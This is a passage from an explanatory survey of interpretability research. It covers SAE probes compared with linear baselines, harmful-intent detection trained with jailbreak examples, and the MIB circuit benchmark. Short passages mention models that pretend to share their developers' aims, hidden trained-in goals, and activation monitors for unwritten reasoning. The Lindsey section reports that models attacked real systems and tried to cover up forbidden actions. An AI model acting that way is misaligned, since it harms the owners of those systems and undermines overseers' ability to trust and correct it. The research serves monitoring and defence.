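Five baselines used the raw activations. Two were logistic regressions, one on the full activations and one on activations compressed to their main directions of variation. The other three were a nearest-neighbour classifier (which uses the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and a small neural network. Every method had ten candidate settings, so by that count all were tuned equally.

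### The toolkit test of added value

Kantamneni and colleagues asked what someone who already has the five baselines would gain from SAE probes. They applied the following procedure, which they call the "quiver of arrows", to each dataset.

1. Train the baselines, pick the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the toolkit, pick the best method on the validation data again, and record its test AUROC.
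3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If B is the set of baselines, S the set of SAE probes, and m*(M) the method in a set M with the best validation score, the added value is

test AUROC of m*(B ∪ S) − test AUROC of m*(B)

Comparing the best test score among SAE probes with the best among baselines favors the group with more methods. Suppose all eleven methods have a true AUROC of 0.90, and the test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.02. On average, the best of the five baselines will score about 0.923 and the best of all eleven methods about 0.932, so the SAE probes will appear to add almost 0.01 even though they are no better than the baselines. If the method is chosen on validation data instead, the expected test score is 0.90 with or without the SAE probes. Real errors are correlated, which makes the false gain smaller but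 doesn't remove it. The toolkit test also matches the decision users face, because they have to choose a method before seeing how it performs on new texts.

This illusion had misled the researchers too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, recalls that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. Once they started choosing the method on validation data, they could no longer tell in advance which would do better on a given dataset, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

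### Results in easy and hard conditions

The toolkit test works only if the validation data resemble the test data. They don't when labels are wrong or when the test texts come from a different distribution, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in those two conditions.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Toolkit test | Slight average loss |
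| Scarce data | 20 sizes of training set, from 2 to 1,024 texts | Toolkit test | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of "yes" texts, from 5% to 95% | Toolkit test | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

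With ample data, the validation step picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. On the other 99, both toolkits used the same method and the added value was exactly zero, so the average loss comes entirely from the 14 where an SAE probe had looked best in validation. In the harder conditions, the validation step picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, still without an average gain. SAE probes can still help on a few datasets when the average gain is near zero, but a user would need a way to recognise those datasets beforehand.

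The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines. But they also narrowed down the available SAEs by their average test scores, which favours the SAE probes a little.

The most instructive failure came from the shifted test data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the researchers translated the test sentences into French. A latent with the description "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent activated most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. It had detected an English phrase, and its description overstated how general it was.

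Irrelevant latents in the probe could also have caused such failures. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model, rank the top eight latents on three of the shifted tasks by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another. These gains are small compared with the living-room latent's fall of 0.35, so the failures came mostly from the relevant latents.

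### Apparent advantages and stronger baselines

An earlier experiment by Anthropic's interpretability team, in October 2024, had the opposite result, with SAE probes slightly ahead on one dataset. *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* presents the work as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting. The classifiers used every token of the text. The team took the highest value across the text of each latent for the SAE probes, and of each raw activation coordinate for the baseline.

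The two operations look alike, but they aren't equally useful. A latent's maximum shows whether something like its concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single coordinate of the raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so the list of maxima combines numbers from unrelated tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly and built a better one, which computes

Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q over all tokens t

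Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector v scores the concept. Softmax turns the values x_t · q into positive weights that add up to one.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maxima over all tokens raised their win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between last-token and all-token versions and the new probe was included among the baselines. These changes rest on few datasets, since the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, but 46 is the only total up to 60 that yields all three percentages.

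Ordinary probes could also do work that seemed to require readable latents. One dataset labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single SAE latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space, which is useful to know when training a detector on this dataset. But when they later ran the ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it too responded most to punctuation.

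Another latent led them to errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It fired on clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". The majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but here the latent did better, agreeing with the vote on the disputed sentences considerably more often.

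Over all sentences, however, the latent and logistic regression agreed with the vote about equally often, so the latent is no better at judging grammar overall. Its gain on the disputed sentences must be offset by a loss on the rest. If a quarter of the sentences are in dispute, every three percentage points gained on them means about one point lost on the others. A single latent has almost no parameters to fit, so it can't learn the labellers' mistakes, which makes it useful for finding them.

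Subhash and Josh write that across these episodes "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the improvements disappeared once they had worked hard on a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. Their supervisor, Neel Nanda, suggested running the logistic regression over unrelated text as a sanity check, and they were surprised that it worked.

They still see a practical case for SAEs. Looking up a latent on Neuronpedia took much less work than building the equivalent baseline. They also doubt the baseline would reveal a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important. They suggest a benchmark in which people do this kind of investigation in a short time, where SAEs might outperform the baseline. Wrong latent descriptions would reduce the time saved. For example, one latent detects Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its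 automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower test on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests from the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They expected that a probe using a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental features of the training data and therefore work better on new kinds of request.

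The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a safety-testing dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into compliance, to some of the harmful requests. These requests kept the label "harmful" even when the jailbreak worked. The team also wrapped some harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that alarming words alone were not a reliable sign of a harmful request. The shifted test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the shifted test had 3,850.

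An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the shifted test. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to find out whether the SAE had discarded something important. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, performance dropped by 0.0018 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on the shifted test. If those figures are in AUROC, the probe on the original activations misranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the shifted test, while the probe on the reconstructions misranked about one in twenty. Testing only on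 familiar data would have missed this problem.

The team suspected that the public SAEs lacked latents for conversation, because Google had trained them on ordinary text, so they trained the SAEs further on chats. This closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

The baseline was nearly perfect, so SAE probes had almost no room to beat it on this task, which limits the conclusions. Smith and colleagues would have counted a close result as encouraging. They also point out that SAEs had helped the linear probe. Early in the project, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data would probably have learned these differences and generalised less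 well. They think they might have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

The DeepMind result agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' result, but the two are not independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of a Gemma-2-9B model and on Gemma Scope dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B with other SAEs. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

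### The dispute over known and unknown concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. Smith and colleagues conclude that usefulness is among the best evidence available. If SAEs are ever to help with ambitious goals, such as recognising when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that was hard before. A fair test is therefore a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, on which SAEs are compared with well-made baselines. One failure may only mean that the task was badly chosen, but the team saw failures in probing, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge, and few successes outside rather contrived settings. They argue that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a large step forward.

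Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, interprets the probing experiments differently, as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that is not specific to SAEs. Marks expects that even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every latent clear, might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

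A reader's comment on the post by Subhash and Josh explains how a perfect dictionary could lose to a baseline. The model may not represent the relevant concept at the chosen layer, or at any layer. The concept may also be a mixture of many simple features, and a sparse probe can use only a few of them. In both cases, a baseline can still do well by combining hundreds of weak clues. The reader proposed letting every method choose among several layers. The researchers called this fair but doubted it would change much, and they agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery.

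Harmful intent illustrates the difficulty because the people who label the data decide what counts as harmful. Another reader in the discussion that Marks joined imagined that the model has its own concept, which overlaps almost entirely with the labellers' idea of harm. A dictionary that found the model's concept would score worse wherever the two differ, while a linear probe learns to match the labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. The model's concept should be more useful for that than the labellers'.

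Nanda replied to Marks that developers need to detect harmful intent whatever the model's concepts are. If linear probes can do this and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs as a practical tool. Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score from SAEs, but took the size of the gap as a sign that they had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs are poor, and the experiments don't show which. The linear probe's success doesn't show which either, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may combine many features.

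Both sides can therefore agree that, in practice, someone who knows the concept and has labels should train an ordinary probe. They still disagree about how much this implies about dictionaries in general. The experiments are strong evidence against the hope that SAEs would split activations into concepts ready for any use, but much weaker evidence against using SAEs for discovery.

Marks also suggests a use between detection and discovery. Suppose a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. A researcher who knows this can read the descriptions of the latents it uses and ablate those that concern gender, without labelled data that separate gender from profession. This method depends on a person understanding the latents, whereas the SAE probes in the main experiments merely used fewer inputs. The attempt by Kantamneni and colleagues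 to drop irrelevant latents comes close to this test, and it brought small gains. In Marks's own example, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise often, since researchers who put as much effort into data as into interpretability could usually collect the missing labels.

### SAEs as tools for discovery

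The evidence that SAEs help with discovery consists mostly of individual findings. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead without saying so. SAEs have also helped investigators uncover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model, a debugging task with a known answer. The question marks in Alpaca and the wrong labels in CoLA are two more examples.

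These finds show that SAEs can turn up things researchers weren't looking for. They don't show how often SAEs do so, how many false leads SAEs produce for each find, or whether a simpler method would have found the same things. Where researchers later tried a simpler method, as with the full stops and the CoLA labels, it generally worked too. But by then they knew what to look for, and a fair comparison would give each method to people who don't. One participant in the exchange with Marks likened SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are helpful for a first look at unfamiliar data but inconsistent, and usually do worse than a supervised method once there is a hypothesis to test. The same participant thought it unclear whether SAEs produce better hypotheses than methods that need neither compute-intensive training nor access to a model's activations.

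### What the two laboratories decided

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that their team would give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. By December, the team had adopted a broader policy. It no longer sought a complete account of how networks work and would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which have checkable results and stand in for a larger safety goal. It advised researchers to try prompting, steering and probes first, and to use complex methods only when those fail. It considered SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but thought that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

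The team said that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to SAEs, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Some new designs reduced the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but it was unclear what a smaller error made possible. Kantamneni and colleagues have some evidence on this from probes they built on eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

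Anthropic's team kept working on SAE dictionaries for longer. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June introduced a new SAE variant and called SAEs a valuable tool. By then Kantamneni had co-led the work on natural language autoencoders, with Marks among the co-authors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a wider change of course in December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

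Lindsey's reasons mostly concern monitoring and investigating models, rather than SAE probes losing to linear ones. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

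## Scoring circuits and features by intervention: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Accurately detecting a property in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods by intervention. A method picks out part of a model, the benchmark changes activations either there or everywhere else, and the score depends on how this affects the output. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for causal variables, such as the digit carried in a sum, which a method has to locate inside an activation.

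Both tracks use four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the arithmetic task, it adds or subtracts numbers with up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task, the prompt includes the colour of an object and the model picks that colour from four lettered options, so it needs no outside knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of school science questions in the same format, divided into an easy and a hard set. Interpretability researchers had studied the first two tasks heavily and the last two very little. Mueller and colleagues included the last two to check that earlier progress wasn't limited to familiar tasks.

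The benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. The circuit track scores a model-task pair only if the model does the task well, which leaves twelve pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. For example, the benchmark pairs "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with "The sum of 42 and 29 is". To ablate a part of the model, it replaces the part's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second, so the substitute is always a value that the model produces. Fixing the pairs stops developers from choosing counterfactuals that suit their method. Developers can test their circuits or features on public data. For the leaderboard, they upload them and the organisers score them on private examples. The private IOI examples use names and objects that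 don't appear in the public training and test data.

### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

The circuit track starts from the faithfulness of a single circuit:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every part ablated. m(C) is the value of m when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and m is a logit difference, the logit of the correct answer (here 91) minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer (here 71).

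Suppose m is 6 in the full network and −4 when every part is ablated, because the network then behaves as if it had been given the other sum. A circuit with m = 3.5 has a faithfulness of (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some parts of a network push the output away from the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may reach m = 10, which gives (10 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 1.4.

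Whether 1.4 is better than 1 depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers used faithfulness for two purposes, sometimes mixing them. Some researchers wanted the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that do harm. The benchmark therefore has two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole network. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

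CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here C_k is the method's circuit when it may keep a proportion k of the network's edges. A better method has a higher CPR and a lower CMD.

Most methods give each part an importance score, and the researcher includes the parts that score above a chosen threshold in the circuit. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, which is usually more faithful, so a comparison based on one circuit per method would depend partly on the thresholds. Scoring each method on circuits of many sizes removes the need to choose a single threshold.

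In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at a few circuit sizes and joins the points using the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends.

| | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, faithfulness | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | CPR 0.95 |
| Method B, faithfulness | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | CPR 0.70 |
| Method A, distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | CMD 0.45 |
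| Method B, distance from 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | CMD 0.30 |

For method A, the two areas are

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95

CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45

So the same measurements give A the better score on CPR and B the better score on CMD. The margin on CMD also depends on how few sizes were measured. A's straight line from 0 to 1.4 crosses 1, and the exact area between the line and 1 is about 0.31, almost the same as B's.

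The real benchmark uses ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. The area weights each size in proportion to the gap around it, so the three largest sizes account for 85% of the score and the six sizes up to 5% account for about 7%. The full network has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, which adds 0.25 to every method's CPR, so even random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32. Someone who wants a circuit small enough to study learns little from either area about the sizes that matter most to them.

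### One unit of size for nodes, edges and neurons

Circuits come in different units. Some methods select whole nodes, which are attention heads or MLP blocks. Others select edges, the connections between nodes, or neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in a node's output. They convert everything into edges by the formula

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the edges in the circuit, u is the node where an edge starts, N_u is the set of neurons in that node, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. For an attention head with 200 outgoing edges and an output of 1,000 numbers, including the whole head adds 200 to the sum. Including three of its connections adds 3, and including one neuron adds 200/1,000, or 0.2.

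This measures all three kinds of circuit on the same scale, but it can favor circuits built from edges. Circuits built from nodes or neurons did poorly in the benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many edges that come with each node. Five attention heads may be easier for a person to study than 500 separate connections, yet the formula counts the heads as the larger circuit.

### The first circuit results

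The table shows results for IOI on the public test data. Attribution patching uses one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of replacing each part, and the integrated version averages several such calculations.

| Method | GPT-2, CMD | GPT-2, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Replacing each edge in turn | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
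| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Integrated attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Attribution patching, neurons | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On GPT-2, four methods are almost tied on CMD, but their CPR ranges from 0.97 to 2.30. On Qwen, plain attribution patching over edges does no better than random circuits on CPR but far better on CMD. Across all tasks and models, integrated attribution patching over edges has the best average on both scores.

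A method can reach a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 because the two values usually come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues kept the parts with the highest scores, which help the correct answer most. For CMD, they kept the parts with the largest scores in either direction. Because they converted scores into circuits differently for each metric, a method with good values for both in the table may not have produced a single circuit that does well on both.

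Replacing each edge in turn measures its effect exactly, yet estimates of the same effect sometimes score better. Mueller and colleagues had to run the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effects of single edges need not add up to the effect of a group. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem in GPT-2. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output in IOI, and backup heads take over when they fail. Replacing the main heads' activations lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, because the backups compensated. Replacing the backups' activations lowered it by 0.74, so scoring one part at a time ranked the backups above the main heads. When the researchers also held other heads later in the network at their normal values to prevent compensation, the main heads' effect was 1.16 and the backups'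 was 0.60.

### Later entries and the effect of overshoot

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task. Another team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. This method had a CMD of 0.01 on Qwen's IOI task but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice task, where plain attribution patching had 0.09. The third team scored whole paths through the network, which worked on GPT-2 (CMD 0.02) but failed on Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. They did not compare how much computation the methods used.

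The competition's tables present every score as a private-test result, but the baseline rows repeat the figures that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test data. On the private data, replacing each edge in turn scored 2.39 on GPT-2, not the 2.30 shown in the table, so the winning CPR of 2.43 leads by 0.04 rather than 0.13.

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that another attribution method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two. The largest improvement on the leaderboard came in September from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trained an ordering of a model's parts directly. Each training step kept a randomly chosen number of top-ranked parts and adjusted the ranking to preserve the correct answer. The method's average CPR on the private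 data was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits moved the logit difference 5.6 times as far from the empty circuit's value as the full network does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that two weaknesses in the metric contribute to such scores. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor values at others, and the area gives most weight to large circuits. They added a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit still ranks the correct answer above the counterfactual one and gives equal weight to equal ratios of size. On this measure their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of part. Mueller and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem. The leaderboard has a second column that passes each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes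 any number into the range from 0 to 1, which turns 5.6 into 0.996 and 1.95 into 0.875.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then used CMD to score Arora and colleagues' released circuits and their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of parts matter by replacing several at once. The released circuits consisted of nodes, whereas the top leaderboard entry consists of edges. Summed over the twelve model-task pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random circuits of edges averaged about 0.72 in the original benchmark, so the method that leads on CPR appears to do worse than random selection on CMD. Most of its CPR lead came from faithfulness above 1.

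Besides CMD, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so that small circuits count for more. By this score, Matryoshka attribution again led on the benchmark's faithfulness test, because its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. The score is a reasonable choice for finding a small circuit that still does the task, but not for finding one that behaves like the model.

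### Whether a circuit is necessary, consistent and specific

Faithfulness doesn't test whether the model needs the circuit, or whether the circuit has anything to do with this task in particular. Vaidyanathan and colleagues test need by ablating the circuit itself. In the notation above, with N∖C for the network without the circuit, their measure is

kill = (m(N) − m(N∖C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A second measure, net, subtracts the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks. The tests covered circuits of attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each measure was averaged over logarithmically spaced circuit sizes. Matryoshka attribution and JuntaLearner were nearly equal on faithfulness (0.58 and 0.59), but JuntaLearner scored higher on kill (0.65 to 0.55) and net (0.48 to 0.36).

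Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. Matryoshka attribution learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit. JuntaLearner's figures here use one configuration per model. Its tuned figures are higher, but they come from choosing the best of dozens of configurations for each task by the same score that the paper reports. Untuned JuntaLearner scores about the same as exact replacement of one head at a time, which scored 0.64 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.47 on net.

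Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied two further properties, consistency and specificity, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits by setting their activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The ranges below cover two attribution methods.

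| Parts | Median consistency | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 78.4% to 88.6% | 0.7 to 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% to 4.5% | 26.8 to 29.4 |

Circuits of whole heads and blocks are consistent, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are less consistent, but ablating a task's own circuit does much more harm than ablating another's. Their consistency, though low, is not accidental, since a neuron with a 10% chance of entering each circuit would almost never appear in half of 1,000 circuits. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE latents resembled neuron circuits. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and they were only slightly more consistent.

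There were exceptions. The parts found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some whole heads and blocks are fairly specific. But ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not reduce accuracy on IOI.

The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that any prompt needs. This probably explains why Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who measured net on attention heads alone, found moderately specific circuits. They left out the MLP blocks because, in GPT-2, replacing the first block's activations disabled every task.

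Li and Subramani also compared the two attribution methods with each other, measuring overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits that one method, integrated attribution patching, found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it hard to speak of a single circuit for a task. A benchmark that ablates each circuit only on its own task can't detect this, because a set of general-purpose blocks may be perfectly faithful on every task.

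### Swapping a named variable between inputs

In the causal-variable track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model adds the units, stores whether to carry a one, and uses that when it adds the tens. A method then has to find features of an activation that hold the carry value.

The test runs the model on a base input, such as 17 + 25, and on a counterfactual input, such as 30 + 47. It then copies the chosen features from the second run into the first. The first sum has a one to carry and the second has none, so if the features encode the carry and nothing else, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of input pairs on which the model gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues call this score faithfulness, a name they also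 use for the circuit track's metric, which is a ratio of logit differences.

A multiple-choice example shows how the test separates two variables in the same activation, the position of the correct answer and its letter. In the base question, the correct option is D, the fourth. In the counterfactual, the options are labeled E, Z, F and L, and the correct one is F, the third. Replacing the base question's value with the counterfactual's should make the model output C, the label of the base question's third option, if the method has found the position, or F if it has found the letter.

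Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its features for the variable in question. It starts with k random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them until swapping the activation along those directions gives the predicted answers. If the columns of Q are the directions, h_b is the base activation and h_c the counterfactual one, the edited activation is

h_b + QQᵀ(h_c − h_b)

Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the answer's position and for the carried digit. The other methods start from existing features: the individual numbers in the activation (again called neurons), the principal components (the main directions in which activations vary), or the latents of public SAEs. For these methods, the researchers trained a mask on the same kind of pairs as DAS to determine which features to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. The scores below are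 averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features | Answer position, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | Answer position, ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons, chosen by a mask | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components, chosen by a mask | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
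| SAE latents, chosen by a mask | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Entire activation | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

The third column of scores comes from RAVEL, an additional dataset about cities that only this track uses. DAS had the highest average in every comparison except the carried digit in Gemma-2, where all methods were at chance. SAE latents had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons that report this percentage for both, by about 7 points on average. When each method uses its best layer, SAE latents score higher than neurons in three of the 16, each time by one point.

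DAS has an advantage over SAEs in this comparison, even though both use examples labelled by the hypothesised algorithm. DAS can learn new directions to fit those labels, while the SAE mask can only select from a dictionary trained earlier without them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised features. The matched comparison is between SAE latents, principal components and neurons, since the same kind of mask selects all three. In that comparison, SAE latents perform worse than neurons, which need no dictionary.

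The procedure may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers swapped only the latents and kept the SAE's reconstruction error from the base input, so any part of the variable that the SAE had failed to capture stayed at its old value. Swapping neurons leaves no such error behind. This disadvantage is fair if the aim is to test the dictionary as a complete set of features, but a low score could reflect either poor latents or missing ones.

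In the shared task, one team replaced the linear projection of DAS with non-linear versions and raised its average on RAVEL in Llama from 75 to about 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries. A sufficiently flexible function can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't represent, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels, so Arad and colleagues ask for further controls before anyone concludes that the features belong to the model. The simpler of the two non-linear versions did about as well as the more flexible one, but it brought no gain on the carried digit.

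### What the two tracks can compare

Within each track, methods with different outputs get a common score. The circuit track can compare a set of heads with a set of edges, and the variable track can compare a latent with a learned direction. The benchmark has no common ranking across the tracks. A CMD of 0.03 and a swap accuracy of 77% concern different claims, and there is no way to convert one into the other. DAS can't enter the circuit track as it stands, because it finds a variable inside one activation and doesn't show how information travels between parts of the model.

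Even within a track, the counterfactual input helps define the task. In the circuit track's version of IOI, the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Bob". A different counterfactual swaps the two original names. The prompt and correct answer are the same in both cases, but the circuit has to account for a different contrast.

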